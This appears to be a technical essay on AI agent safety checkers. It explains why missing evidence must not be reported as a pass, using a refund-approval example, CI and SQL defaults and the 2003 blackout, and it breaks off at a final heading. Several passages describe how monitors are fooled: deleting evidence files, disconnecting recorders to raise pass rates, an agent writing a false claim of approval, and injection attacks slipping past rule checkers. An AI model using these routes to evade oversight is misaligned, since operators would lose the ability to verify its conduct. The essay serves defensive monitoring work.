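# Telling "not observable" apart from a pass in safety checkers

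## What a safety checker does and what its verdicts mean

A safety checker is a program, a model or a written procedure that reads a record of what a system did and returns a verdict on whether the system kept a rule. The verdict depends on what reached the record. The design of a home COVID-19 test reflects the same dependence. Its strip can show a coloured line in a control area marked C and another in a test area marked T. According to *How to Test for COVID-19 at Home*, from North Carolina's state health department (NCDHHS), a line at C with none at T is a negative result. If no line appears at C, the result is invalid, and the user should discard the strip and take a new test.

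On a COVID-19 rapid test, neither a blank strip nor a negative strip has a line at T, so someone who looked only at T would read both as negative. The control line at C distinguishes them, because it appears on the negative strip but not on the blank one. CDC's *Self-Testing At Home or Anywhere* explains an invalid result as a test that did not work properly. NHS's *COVID-19 rapid lateral flow test* states that when a result could not be read, "it's not possible to say" whether the person had COVID-19. A safety checker that reports only the violations it found has no equivalent of the control line, so its users cannot tell a clean run from one that the checker did not properly observe.

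### From the system to the report

Suppose a customer-service agent is an AI system that reads complaints and calls software tools to settle them. Its operator sets one rule, that the agent may not issue a refund above $500 without prior human approval. Such rules are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of research papers and products for controlling agents, counts 15 production systems that pause the agent and hand a decision to a person.

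Checking such a rule against a run is part of runtime verification, which *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) describes as checking whether a program's current execution satisfies a property of interest. Instrumentation records what the system does, the checker applies the rule to that record to reach a verdict, and the verdict goes into a report that somebody acts on. Evidence can be lost at any of these steps.

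The record a checker needs may not exist. If a supervisor approves a refund by nodding across a desk, software has nothing to capture. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a way to record approvals for actions that nobody can undo. The agent's runtime writes one entry when the agent requests the action, another when the approver decides, and a third when the action succeeds or fails. All three carry the same request identifier, so a checker can match one approval to one refund.

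Instrumentation is the set of hooks, loggers and sensors that produce the record. *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, a blog post by the developer of AgentTrace, an open-source recorder for coding agents, describes how little each instrument covers. A hook receives only the events its host program sends. A proxy, a relay between the agent and its tools, receives only the requests that pass through it, and a wrapper around a function registers only calls to that function. A process the agent starts outside these paths leaves no event in the record. A blind spot is a kind of event that could matter to the rule but that the instrumentation does not capture. Engineers create some blind spots on purpose. Bartocci and Grosu describe monitors that switch themselves off at intervals because recording everything would slow a program that has to meet real-time deadlines.

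The record, also called a log or trace, is the sequence of events that the checker receives, and it can lack events that the instruments captured. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which many machines report to one central checker. Messages can arrive late, get lost, or be suppressed by an adversary, so the checker cannot tell an idle machine from one whose reports never arrived. Protection against tampering does not solve the problem of missing events. AgentTrace can link its events in a chain of hashes, short fingerprints that expose later edits, but its developer points out that an intact chain cannot show that the recorder captured every important event.

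A careless search can miss an event that is in the record. *"Not found" is not "does not exist"*, an essay on agents that search for things, describes an agent asked to verify an event. One of its queries put a display name into a field that expected an ID, and the search service returned an empty result instead of an error. Another query wrote its output to a file that the agent never opened. The agent wrongly reported that the event had never happened.

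To apply the rule, a checker has to recognise refunds and approvals among the recorded events, and this step can also go wrong. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded agent runs through a checker that identified approvals by looking for keywords in tool names. The keyword "ack" also matched unrelated tools for the chat service Slack, and some tools that only read data were counted as approvals. After a false approval, the checker flags nothing for the rest of the run. When the researchers corrected the matching, the share of successful attacks that the checker flagged rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

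A checker with too few labels can give different situations the same verdict. The verifier in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) has two labels, MET and UNMET. When its search budget runs out before it has settled a criterion, it returns UNMET and attaches a marker for missing evidence. If someone copies the label into a summary without the marker, readers can't tell an unsettled criterion from one that was found to be unmet. A count of zero can be ambiguous in the same way. For two weeks, the release gate in *Silent Success* (2026) could not distinguish "no violation" from "nothing examined".

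### Five runs of the refund agent

Suppose the operator's recorder has two inputs, the refund tool and the channel supervisors use to approve refunds. Five runs of the agent then lead to five different verdicts.

| Run | What the record holds | State of the recording | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved refund | Approval of an $820 refund, then the refund | Both inputs complete | Pass |
| Unapproved refund | An $820 refund, no approval | Both inputs complete | Violation |
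| Refund with approvals unrecorded | An $820 refund, no approval | Refunds complete; approval channel not connected | Not observable |
| Small refunds only | Refunds of $40 and $310 | Both inputs complete | Not applicable |
| Crashed checker | An $820 refund, and perhaps an approval | Irrelevant, since the checker stopped before it finished | Checker error |

A pass means the available evidence shows that the agent kept the rule, and a violation means it shows that the agent broke the rule. "Not observable" means the available evidence shows neither. "Not applicable" means the evidence shows that the situation the rule governs never arose. A checker error means the checker failed to run or finish, so there is no verdict on the rule.

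The unapproved refund and the refund with approvals unrecorded leave identical events, one refund of $820 and no approval. They differ in whether the recorder would have captured an approval if a supervisor had given one. It would have if the channel was connected, so in that case the missing event is evidence that nobody approved the refund. A disconnected channel would leave the same record whether or not a supervisor had approved.

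*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) states that a missing record of an event does not show that the event didn't happen. Its method for reaching verdicts, which also works here, is to consider every complete run that could have produced exactly the records at hand. If all of those runs break the rule, the records support a violation; if none does, they rule it out; if only some do, the verdict is unknown. When the approval channel is disconnected, the possible runs include one in which a supervisor consented and one in which no supervisor did, so the verdict is unknown.

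The recording has to be complete only for the period that matters. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026), which judges whether agents carried out duties such as cancelling an order, requires a known deadline and a recording that extends through it. Under the refund rule, the deadline is the refund itself, so the recorder must cover the approval channel from the earliest time an approval would count until the money goes out. An outage in the minutes before the refund changes the verdict from a violation to "not observable", but one after the refund has no effect. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (2026) sets the same condition for software tests that span several devices, where a missing event can establish a failure only if the whole interval was observed.

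Some systems make missing events detectable. *Agentao* (2026), a framework for running tool-using agents, specifies that every attempted tool call should have a permission-decision event in the record. A call without one is an anomaly, though someone still has to find out whether the agent bypassed the permission step or the recorder missed it. An evidence contract goes further by defining which events must be present before a checker may return a given verdict.

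A checker can find no approvals for very different reasons, as the replay study by Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues shows. Their checker applied five rules like the refund rule, each requiring an earlier approval for some class of risky action. They ran it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether instructions planted in an agent's data can hijack the agent. None of the 6,899 recorded GPT-4o runs contains an approval, because each run has a single user message, which states the task at the start, and the user never gets a later turn to approve anything. The checker therefore flagged actions only for being of a risky type, and it fired on 36 of 123 runs that contained no attack (29.3%).

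The researchers then counted approvals in τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail service tasks whose policy requires the agent to ask before changing anything. A search of the tool names again found no approvals. But in 52.5% of the 1,980 runs, the user had given permission in an ordinary message before the change. A checker that read only tool calls would have missed these approvals.

A verdict of "not applicable" needs as much evidence as a verdict of "violation". If the refund tool's log had a gap, the absence of a large refund from the record would not show that the agent had issued none. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* therefore does not allow a pass when it is unknown whether the requirement applies. *Beyond Corrected Memory* classifies a case as "no violation" when it is proven that no duty applied. This is correct, but a separate label is better, because a month in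 which the agent issued only small refunds gives no information about how it treats large ones.

Whether a rule applies to a run also depends on the rule's wording. *Agent System Operations* (2026) includes a sample log from a refund agent in which a policy step finds the customer eligible, but the payment interface then rejects the refund because a field is missing. A rule about issued refunds does not apply to that run because no money moved, though a rule about attempted refunds might. The eligibility finding would not count as an approval under either rule, because it came from software.

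Checker errors need a different fix from missing evidence. An operator can rerun a crashed checker on the same record and may get a verdict. But rerunning a checker on a record without approvals will give the same result until somebody connects the approval channel or asks the supervisor. *AgentEval* (2026), a method for assessing agents that change the state of their surroundings, likewise separates an interrupted execution, which it treats as a measurement failure, from a finding that the facts establish neither conclusion. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) applies the same distinction to single facts, tagging a failed lookup differently from one that succeeded and found nothing. Whether the empty result counts as a real negative depends on what the source covers.

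The strip without a control line is closest to the crashed checker. The refund with unrecorded approvals is more awkward, because it resembles a strip fed with clean liquid from a tube that nobody put a swab into. That strip can still develop its control line and look negative. Evidence that a checker ran therefore doesn't show that it had the right material to read.

### Coverage and sensitivity

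Coverage is one of two quantities that describe how much a checker can miss. It is the share of relevant events that were observed, or of planned checks that were run. If the agent issued 200 refunds above $500 in a month and the recorder captured the approval channel for 150 of them, coverage is 75%. The other 50 are "not observable", however well the checker works.

Sensitivity is the probability that the checker flags a violation whose events it can see. A home COVID-19 test can likewise miss an infection even when its control line appears. FDA's *Understanding At-Home OTC COVID-19 Antigen Diagnostic Test Results* explains that antigen tests, the usual kind for home use, are less likely than laboratory molecular tests to detect the virus, especially early in an infection. The FDA therefore asks people with symptoms to test at least twice over three days after a negative result, and people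 without symptoms at least three times over five days.

Agent checkers also miss harmful actions that appear in their input. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues ran their five rules on STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking tool calls ends in a harmful one. The checker's input always included the harmful call, but the checker flagged it in only 347 chains, about 72%. The other 136 ended in actions that none of the five rules described, such as spam-rule edits and calendar changes, so more logging would not have caught them. The 50 refunds without a recorded approval channel do need more logging, because no improvement to the rules would settle them. To work out the probability that a violation went undetected in a month without alarms, an operator needs to know both what share of violations appear in the checker's input and what share of those the rules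 flag.

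## How missing data comes to be reported as a pass

A release gate is a step in a software pipeline that lets a new version proceed only if certain checks succeed. The gate in *Silent Success* passed a run in 48 seconds even though one group of checks had not run, and it kept passing builds without those checks for about two weeks. Dong Hyeon Jeon, the independent researcher who documented the case, found no coding error in the ordinary sense, since every component did what it was written to do.

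### A gate that passed without running its checks

The gate protected a system that looks for particular conditions in stored sensor readings. A set of specifications described those conditions and the result a correct detector should give for each. Two checks were meant to catch false positives, where the detector fires though nothing is wrong, and another eight tested consistency.

On this run, the test environment had not initialised one of the databases that the specifications read, so every check that used it stopped with an error. Neither of the two false-positive checks completed, and only six of the eight consistency checks did. The gate still reported no false positives and no inconsistencies. The only outward sign of trouble was that the run finished quickly because much of the work was never done, and a short running time can look like good performance.

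Two rules decided whether the build passed. The first counted the failures among the cases that had produced a result and passed the build if there were none. With no results, the count was zero, so the build passed. The second combined the results into a single answer about whether everything was consistent, and failed the build only if that answer equalled False. With no results, the combination gave a placeholder for "no answer", which does not equal False, so this rule also passed the build.

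A few lines of code can contain both mistakes, along with a third that often contributes to them. In this pseudo-code, a gate tests the refund agent on a list of cases, and `run` returns null when a case could not run.

```
results  = [run(case) for case in cases]
finished = [r for r in results if r is not null]

# 1. "all" over an empty list
if all(r.kept_rule for r in finished):
    report("pass")              # also happens when finished is empty

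# 2. a null compared with False
consistent = combine(finished)  # null when finished is empty
if consistent == False:
    report("fail")
else:
    report("pass")              # null is not False, so it ends up here

# 3. an error caught as a warning
try:
    refunds = load_refund_log()
except ConnectionError:
    warn("refund log unavailable")
    refunds = []                # "no data" has become "no refunds"
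```

In logic, a statement about every member of a group is true if the group has no members, because no member can contradict it. Programming languages usually follow this convention, so `all` returns true for an empty list. The convention is harmless as long as people remember which group the statement covers. A reader of the verdict wants to know about every case in `cases`, but the verdict covers only those in `finished`.

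Null is neither True nor False, so code that tests only for False wrongly handles null the same way as True.

The caught error is harder to find because it can occur long before the verdict. Once the handler has replaced an unreadable refund log with an empty list, every later step receives well-formed input, and a checker that searches the list for refunds above $500 flags nothing. If the same handler had emptied the approval log instead, every large refund would have looked unapproved, and somebody would soon have investigated the false alarms. A missing refund log reduces the number of alerts, so it doesn't prompt an investigation.

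In the gate that Jeon studied, the original error became a pass after going through five layers, each of which an engineer could defend on its own. The pipeline waited for one database to be ready but not for the other, which was reachable before it was initialised and returned "not found". The step that loads test data caught this error, printed a warning that infrastructure was unavailable and carried on. Each affected check then recorded a null result and the accurate label "unavailable". The violation count included only checks with results, and the consistency rule compared its placeholder with False.

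The gate filtered out the checks without results, which were the ones that would have exposed the problem. The specifications implied how many checks should have run, but no step compared that with the number that actually ran.

### What the repair changed

The repair added a third value, "unable to determine", which fails the build, though other teams might choose a different policy. The gate now counts the expected checks from their definitions, so the count rises when somebody adds a check, and compares it with the number that ran. Each section of the output also shows both numbers. The consistency rule now fails the build on any answer other than True.

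The next build failed, even though the same six of eight consistency checks passed as in the previous two weeks. Builds passed again only after the gaps in the test environment were gone, with counts of eight of eight and seven of seven. Six of the eleven regression tests for the new rule failed against the old code, because the old code passed a run with no results. Jeon advises anyone who builds a gate to include a test input in which every check fails to run, since an input in which every check succeeds can never reveal the fault.

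In the terms of the refund example, the repaired logic looks like this:

```
if any(r.broke_rule for r in finished):
    report("violation")
elif len(finished) < expected_count:
    report("not observable")
else:
    report("pass")
```

The comparison only helps if `expected_count` comes from a source the filter has not changed. Jeon learned this from a checker meant to keep identifying terms out of the paper's own files. The checker dropped deleted files from its list before counting, so it counted only three of four changed files, and "three of three" looked like full coverage. It also dropped renamed files, so a renamed file containing a forbidden term passed with a count of zero.

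The repair made the gate report how many checks ran, but that count does not measure how sensitive the checks are. The gate printed detection results without acting on them, so a specification could run, fail to detect the condition it was for, and still let the build pass. Separate work on the same specifications later found a detector that was firing by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points. If it had stopped firing, the repaired gate would not have reported a problem.

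The evidence for this case has limits, most of which are stated in the paper. It comes from one author, who withheld the name of the system, so outsiders cannot inspect the gate. The two rules above decided the recorded run, but nobody listed all of the gate's rules to see whether others had the same flaw. *Silent Success* adds eight more cases in which someone took a description of a system as proof of its state, two of them from public software projects. The author was looking for such cases and kept no count of systems without the mistake, so the collection shows how the mistake happens but cannot be used to estimate how often.

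### Skipped jobs and unknown values

Some widely used software counts missing results as success by design, and its documentation says so. GitHub, a platform where programmers store and combine code, lets a project require certain checks to succeed before a change can merge. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job reports its status as "Success" and does not prevent a merge, even if the check is required. This is reasonable when "skipped" means "not applicable". For example, a correction to a help page does not need database tests, and blocking the merge until they ran would delay it needlessly.

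But GitHub also skips a job when a job it depends on fails. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, written for a server version discontinued in April 2026, warns that the skipped job then reports no failure and that the change may still be able to merge. Suppose one job sets up a test environment, a second runs the refund agent's safety tests in it, and only the safety tests are required. If the setup crashes, GitHub skips the safety tests, and the requirement may count as met. The documented remedy is a condition called `always()`, which makes the dependent job run regardless of how the earlier job ended.

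The same page describes a different outcome when a filter skips an entire workflow (the file that groups several jobs) because a change touched none of the listed folders. The required check then stays "Pending" and blocks the merge. Skipping a job and skipping a whole workflow therefore have different effects, and a developer who has seen one case could easily guess wrong about the other.

CircleCI, which runs such checks for its customers, used to report skipped jobs as failures. *Skipped Status Will Now Return Success* announced that CircleCI would report them as successes from April 2025, to match GitHub, but the company postponed the change after feedback from users. *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* then announced that CircleCI had dropped the plan and would send GitHub no status for skipped jobs, partly because required checks could otherwise be bypassed. A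 required check with no status remains unmet, so a skipped job doesn't count as a pass.

Databases have a similar default. In SQL, the standard language for relational databases, a CHECK constraint is a condition that every new row must meet. An operator could write the refund rule as one:

```
CREATE TABLE refunds (
    amount    numeric,
    approval  text,
    CHECK (amount <= 500 OR approval = 'granted')
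);
```

If someone enters a refund of $820 with the approval "refused", both halves of the condition are false and the database rejects the row. If the approval field is empty, the database stores a null, and comparing that null with "granted" gives unknown. The first half is still false, so the whole condition is unknown. According to the documentation for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a check constraint is satisfied if its expression is true or null. The database therefore accepts an $820 refund with no recorded approval.

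In *Documentation clairification?, CHECK constraints*, Pinc (2004) asked on a PostgreSQL mailing list whether check constraints fail only on false and pass on unknown. Tom Lane replied that this follows the SQL specification, so the behavior isn't specific to one product. PostgreSQL's remedy is a second constraint that forbids nulls in the column. Staff then have to enter something for every refund, such as "not required" for a small one, so an empty field can no longer stand for both "nobody needed to approve this" and "we don't know".

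### Vacuous passes in hardware verification

Hardware engineers were already calling passes of this kind "vacuous" decades ago. They use model checking, in which a program explores the states that a model of a design can reach and tests whether a formula holds in them. A standard example is the formula "every request is eventually acknowledged". It holds if the model's surroundings never send a request, but an engineer can't learn from that pass whether the design acknowledges requests.

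Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh set out a way to detect this in a 2001 paper. In their definition, as *Silent Success* gives it, part of a formula affects the formula in a given model if replacing that part with something else can change whether the formula is true. A formula is vacuous in that model if it has a part that doesn't affect it. For example, the refund rule is that whenever the agent issues a refund above $500, a human has approved it first. In a model where the agent can pay out at most $400, the rule is true, and it stays true if we replace "a human has approved it first" with "it is raining" or a contradiction. The pass is vacuous because the approval clause doesn't affect the rule in that model.

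*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) quotes a report by Beer and colleagues on hardware verification at IBM. In first formal verification runs, typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid, meaning they held without testing what their author cared about. Such a result "always points to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. The figure comes from first runs at one company, so it is weak evidence of the rate in other kinds of checker. It does show that specialists with rigorous tools regularly produced these vacuous passes and needed a second automatic check to find them.

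The word "always" may be too strong. Ben-David, one of the four who made the original claim, later wrote with Kupferman in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find many vacuity results highly informative but regard others as meaningless.

A model checker works from a complete model, whereas logs can have gaps. If the model contains no large refund, then none can happen in it, and the proper label is "not applicable". *Silent Success* points out that when Ball and Kupferman extended vacuity to test suites, they assumed a system that responds to every input, so each test produces a run to judge. Their formalism therefore cannot represent what went wrong in the release gate, where a check crashed and dropped out of the list. They also count a suite as passed if every test in it is accepted, so an empty suite passes.

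Hill calls the software version a "vacuous pass", meaning that a verifier accepts something although a comparison it should have made was absent, bypassed or never examined the content. His verifier reads bundles of evidence files and checks that the headline numbers match the files. An outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, submitted a bundle that listed 9,999 verdicts when the evidence contained three. He had replaced one evidence file with the four characters "null" and updated the file's hash to match. The verifier recomputed the totals from a file with no data, found no mismatch and printed a pass.

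Here the person who wanted the pass chose what to leave out, whereas in the release gate the data was missing by accident. Hill cites a similar flaw in cosign, a tool that verifies signed statements about software. When asked to verify one type of statement, cosign could report success even if the software carried only a validly signed statement of another type. When a checker treats missing evidence as a pass, anyone who controls its input can get a pass by deleting evidence, which takes far less skill than forging it.

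Knowing about the error did little to stop Jeon and Hill from making it. Jeon counts eleven recurrences during the work on *Silent Success*, several in tools built to prevent it. Hill counts seven times when his own measuring tools reported success while measuring nothing, once with a perfect score. He turned to mutation testing, which deliberately breaks a verifier to check whether its tests detect the fault. Both found their tools' faults by running or probing them. Jeon had read the faulty checker's code several times without seeing the problem, because it was a missing comparison rather than an incorrect line.

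### The alarm failure of August 2003

People who watch a screen for alarms can also make the inference built into the release gate. *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* (Shepard, 2003) describes a blackout on 14 August 2003 that spread across eight US states and Canada and cut power to 50 million people. It began in the part of the grid run by FirstEnergy, a utility based in Akron, Ohio. FirstEnergy's operators relied on a control system that sounded an alarm when equipment changed state or a measurement crossed a limit.

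According to the official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing one event. New data piled up behind that event and overflowed the software's buffers, and no further alarms appeared. FirstEnergy's system had no alarm for its own failure, though alarm systems can include one. The rest of the control system went on collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring grid operators. FirstEnergy's staff could have found these measurements by paging through their displays by hand, but they had no reason to, because a quiet screen normally meant that nothing had changed.

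Their belief that all was well also led them to discount a warning from outside. At 14:27 a high-voltage line between FirstEnergy and its neighbour AEP disconnected and reconnected itself. AEP's staff saw the fault and telephoned five minutes later to ask about it. FirstEnergy's alarm system had failed, so its operator had no alarm or log entry for the event, and he dismissed the call as inaccurate or irrelevant to his system. A false pass can do more damage than no verdict, because people use it to reject true reports that contradict it.

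Several other signs were also falsely reassuring. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages when the server that hosted the alarms failed at 14:41 and when its backup failed at 14:54. They restarted the main server by 15:08, and when the startup diagnostics showed that all expected processes were running, they concluded that they had solved the problem. The alarm process was running but still frozen, and nobody asked the operators whether alarms had come back. In the control room, paper charts kept scrolling while the pens repeated the last valid measurement, which drew a flat line. The investigators found no indication that anyone noticed.

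Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major transmission lines failed after touching overgrown trees. An operator first told the computer staff about the missing alarms at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm arrived. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that more than 90 minutes passed before operators began to suspect the alarm software.

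A second monitoring tool gave no warning that afternoon, for a much simpler reason. MISO, which coordinated reliability for FirstEnergy's region, had a program that estimated the state of the grid every five minutes. An analyst switched off the automatic schedule to fix a data problem and got a good result by running the program manually. He or she then went to lunch without switching the schedule back on. Someone noticed at about 14:40, but further data problems kept the tool from working properly until 16:04, about two minutes before the failures began to cascade across the region.

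The alarm failure was only part of the cause. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also blames FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system, its neglect of tree trimming, and weak diagnostic support from the regional coordinator. Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout, but they would have alerted the operators to the line failures while there was still time to consider a response.

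### Why the reported pass rate rises as coverage falls

We can calculate the effect of counting missing data as a pass. Suppose the refund agent completes 1,000 runs in which the rule applies and breaks the rule in 20 of them, so the true share of compliant runs is 98%. The checker has a sensitivity of 0.9 and never raises a false alarm. Assume also that coverage is counted in runs and that violations are equally common in captured and uncaptured runs.

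On average the checker then flags 20 × 0.9 × coverage violations, or 18 at full coverage. If the report counts every other run as a pass, the reported pass rate is

pass rate = 1 − (18 × coverage) / 1,000.

| Coverage | Violations flagged | Runs reported as passes | Reported pass rate | Violations hidden among the passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 982 | 98.2% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 991 | 99.1% | 11 |
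| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 20 |

The agent behaves identically in all three rows. Coverage has a minus sign in the formula because only flagged violations can lower the pass rate, and the checker can't flag a violation it doesn't observe. A checker with no information therefore reports a perfect score. A run that breaks the rule has a 10% chance of going unflagged at full coverage and a 55% chance at half coverage. At zero coverage the chance is 100%, so the checker raises no flags whether the agent kept the rule or broke it.

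Real data loss may be worse than the table assumes. If all 20 violations fell in the half of the runs that the recorder missed, the report would show 100% at a coverage of 0.5. This is plausible when one fault causes both problems, for example when an overloaded server drops log entries and also lets refunds through before a supervisor has answered. It is also likely when somebody deliberately removes the incriminating records, as D'Erme did to make his point.

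Missing data also distorts comparisons between systems. A second agent that breaks the rule 40 times in 1,000 runs, twice as often as the first, gets a pass rate of 98.2% if the recorder captures half of its runs, the same score the first agent gets when all of its runs are recorded. Trends over time can be distorted in the same way. If half of the recorders fail between one month and the next, the reported violation rate falls from 1.8% to 0.9%, and the agent appears to have become twice as safe. A team under pressure to reach 99% could get there by disconnecting half of the recorders, which is much easier than improving the agent.

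A report avoids this problem if it calculates the pass rate only from the runs the checker observed. At half coverage, the checker observed 500 runs and flagged 9, so the report gives a pass rate of 98.2% (491 of 500) and lists the other 500 runs as "not observable". At zero coverage, the checker observed no runs, so the report gives no pass rate.

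## What a partial record can and cannot decide

A partial record can show whether a system followed a rule only if all the sequences of events that could have produced the record comply with the rule, or all of them break it. If some comply and others don't, further analysis of the record can't produce a reliable verdict, and the operator needs more evidence.

### Two histories behind one log

Suppose the operator's recorder captures refunds but not phone calls, and supervisors sometimes approve refunds by phone. The log for one afternoon has a single entry, an $820 refund at 14:10. In one possible history, a supervisor approved the refund by phone at 14:05. In another, nobody approved it. The agent kept the rule in the first history and broke it in the second. The log is the same in both, so a checker that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both, and either "pass" or "violation"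 would be wrong for one of them.

Huang (2026) proves the general result in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*. Let q(z) be the observation that the checker receives from a full run z, and let f(z) be true if the run keeps the rule. A checker h that is right about every run, so that h(q(z)) = f(z), exists if and only if all runs with the same observation have the same value of f.

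To prove this, suppose such a checker h exists and two runs z and z′ give the same observation. Then f(z) = h(q(z)) = h(q(z′)) = f(z′), so the rule gives the same result for both runs. Conversely, if the rule always gives the same result for runs with the same observation, we can define h by assigning each observation its runs' shared result. Huang notes that this converse proves a checker exists but doesn't show that anyone could compute it.

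The proof does not depend on how the checker works, so the result applies to a keyword search, a language model or a committee of auditors. Any of these checkers can do better only by changing q, for example by obtaining the phone records. A message from the agent claiming phone approval would also change q, but an agent could write that message without having approval, and then two histories would again share one record.

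The log of this run contains no evidence that the run was compliant. Unapproved refunds may be rare, which would make "pass" usually right, but an operator would have to learn that from other runs.

Guessing does not help either. Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, consider a safe world and a harmful world that produce records with the same distribution, and a checker that may use random numbers or abstain. For the refund log, let the checker return "pass" with probability p, "violation" with probability v, and abstain with probability r. These probabilities are the same in both worlds because the records are. "Pass" is an error in the harmful world and "violation" is an error in the safe one, so the two error rates are p and v. They add up to 1 − r, and the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum:

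worst error rate ≥ (1 − r) / 2.

A checker that abstains 20% of the time is therefore wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two worlds. This minimum error rate reaches zero only if the checker always abstains on such records. Behera and Payal present this as a standard statistical argument applied to agent audits, not as a new principle.

### Defining the verdict by completions

A completion of a record is a full history that could have produced it. Under Han's method, the verdict is a pass if every completion follows the rule, a violation if none does, and "not observable" otherwise.

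If no completion of the partial record contains a refund above $500, the checker returns "not applicable" instead of a pass. No checker that avoids all errors can decide more cases than this definition does, because when the completions disagree, either definite verdict would be wrong for at least one of them.

The definition depends on which histories count as possible. For the refund log, we assumed that the recorder does not invent refunds and that it misses every phone call. If we also knew that the payment system refuses any refund above $500 without a supervisor's approval code, the history in which nobody approved the refund would be impossible, and the same one-line log would support a pass.

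Huang analyses a step that checks each proposed action before it happens, and finds that it can guarantee a prohibition in every run. This requires every relevant call to go through the step, and the facts it checks must still hold when the action happens. If the agent can reach the payment system by another route, the pass is unjustified. An evidence contract states such assumptions before anyone looks at the result.

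The definition also needs a safeguard against the empty-list error from the release gate. Suppose the operator assumes that the payment system logs a request before every refund, but the log contains a refund with no request. No history fits both the log and the assumption, so there are no completions. It is then true both that every completion keeps the rule and that none does. A checker should therefore first test whether any completion exists. If none does, it should return "not observable" and report the contradiction, because either the log or the assumption is wrong.

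### Where three-valued tables give up too early

Listing completions can take a long time. Ten unknown yes-or-no facts give up to 1,024 combinations to try, and each further unknown doubles that number. A faster method evaluates a rule one clause at a time, marking each clause true, false or unknown. The usual truth tables for combining these values come from the logician Stephen Kleene.

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
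|---|---|---|---|
| True | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| False | Unknown | False | Unknown |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Negating an unknown value also gives unknown. SQL uses the same truth tables, so the constraint on the $820 refund with an empty approval field evaluated to unknown.

Kleene's tables can say "unknown" when the completions agree. Suppose a domestic refund above $500 needs a manager's approval, and a foreign one needs approval from either a manager or a finance officer. The log shows a large refund that a manager approved, but the customer's country is missing. The rule is

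(domestic and manager) or (not domestic and (manager or finance)).

"Domestic" is unknown and "manager" is true, so the first bracket is unknown. "Not domestic" is also unknown, so the second bracket is unknown, and the tables return unknown for the whole rule. But the country is either domestic or not, and the manager's approval is enough in both cases. Every completion satisfies the rule, so the verdict is a pass. The tables don't return a pass because they evaluate "domestic" and "not domestic" separately, without using the fact that exactly one of them is true.

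This mistake is relatively safe because it never creates a false pass. Whenever the tables return true or false, every completion gives the same result. The only errors are extra "not observable" verdicts. A checker can run the tables first and list completions only for the cases that remain unknown.

### What gaps do to three common rules

Many safety rules forbid an event, require an event, or forbid one event unless another has happened first. The refund rule is the third kind. Huang writes the general version as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Whenever the agent executes a risky action, the formula requires that an approval has occurred by then.

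In the table, X might be a refund and Y its approval. We assume that the run has ended, that the recorder can miss events but cannot invent them, and that its timestamps are right. "Gaps" means that the recorder may have missed any kind of event at any time.

| Rule | What the record shows | Verdict if the record has gaps | Verdict if it is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| X never happens | An X | Violation | Violation |
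| X never happens | No X | Not observable | Pass |
| X must happen | An X | Pass | Pass |
| X must happen | No X | Not observable | Violation |
| No X without an earlier Y | Every X follows its Y | Not observable | Pass |
| No X without an earlier Y | An X with no earlier Y | Not observable | Violation |
| No X without an earlier Y | No X | Not observable | Not applicable |

For the first two rules, one recorded X is enough to decide whether the agent complied, however much else is missing. An incomplete record can therefore prove that the agent broke a prohibition or met an obligation, but it cannot prove that the agent kept a prohibition or failed to meet an obligation.

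The refund rule is harder to decide from a partial record, because neither verdict follows from recorded events alone. A violation requires that no approval occurred, and a pass requires that there were no other refunds. In practice, an operator often knows that one log is complete and the other is not, which allows more verdicts than the table does. If the approval log is complete and the refund log has gaps, a recorded refund with no approval is still a violation, since finding a missing refund would not change that. But if every recorded refund has an approval, the result is "not observable", since a missing refund might not have been approved.

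If instead the refund log is complete but the approval log has gaps, a run passes when the record contains an approval for every large refund. If any large refund has no recorded approval, the run is "not observable". A run with no large refunds is "not applicable", regardless of the gaps. Across many runs, the same reasoning gives lower and upper bounds on the number of violations.

A small change in a rule's wording can change how a gap in the record affects what a checker can conclude. One rule in Huang's study forbids an agent at a phone company from restoring a customer's line after a record has shown that the contract ended. If the record being checked contains these two events in that order, it proves a violation, whatever else is missing. Gaps can therefore hide a violation of this rule but cannot make compliant behavior look like one. The refund rule differs, because a missing approval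 can make a compliant refund look like a violation.

The record may also contain both events without reliably showing which came first, for example when two servers with different clocks logged them. If an approval and a refund have timestamps one second apart and the clocks can differ by five seconds, some completions of the record put the approval first and others put the refund first. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) defines verdicts that stay the same when independent events swap places in the log. However, the monitors that compute these verdicts can grow faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials as the rule gets longer.

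Completeness is easiest to handle separately for each kind of event. In *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS 2 Robot Architectures*, Damera and Baras (2026) built a monitor that compares a robot's running software with its design. They prove that the comparison decides whether the two match, provided the monitor's observation is complete for each kind of item it compares. If the design leaves a value open, the monitor counts the item as "not compared" rather than as a match. In one test, this applied to two of ten message settings.

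### Runs that have not finished

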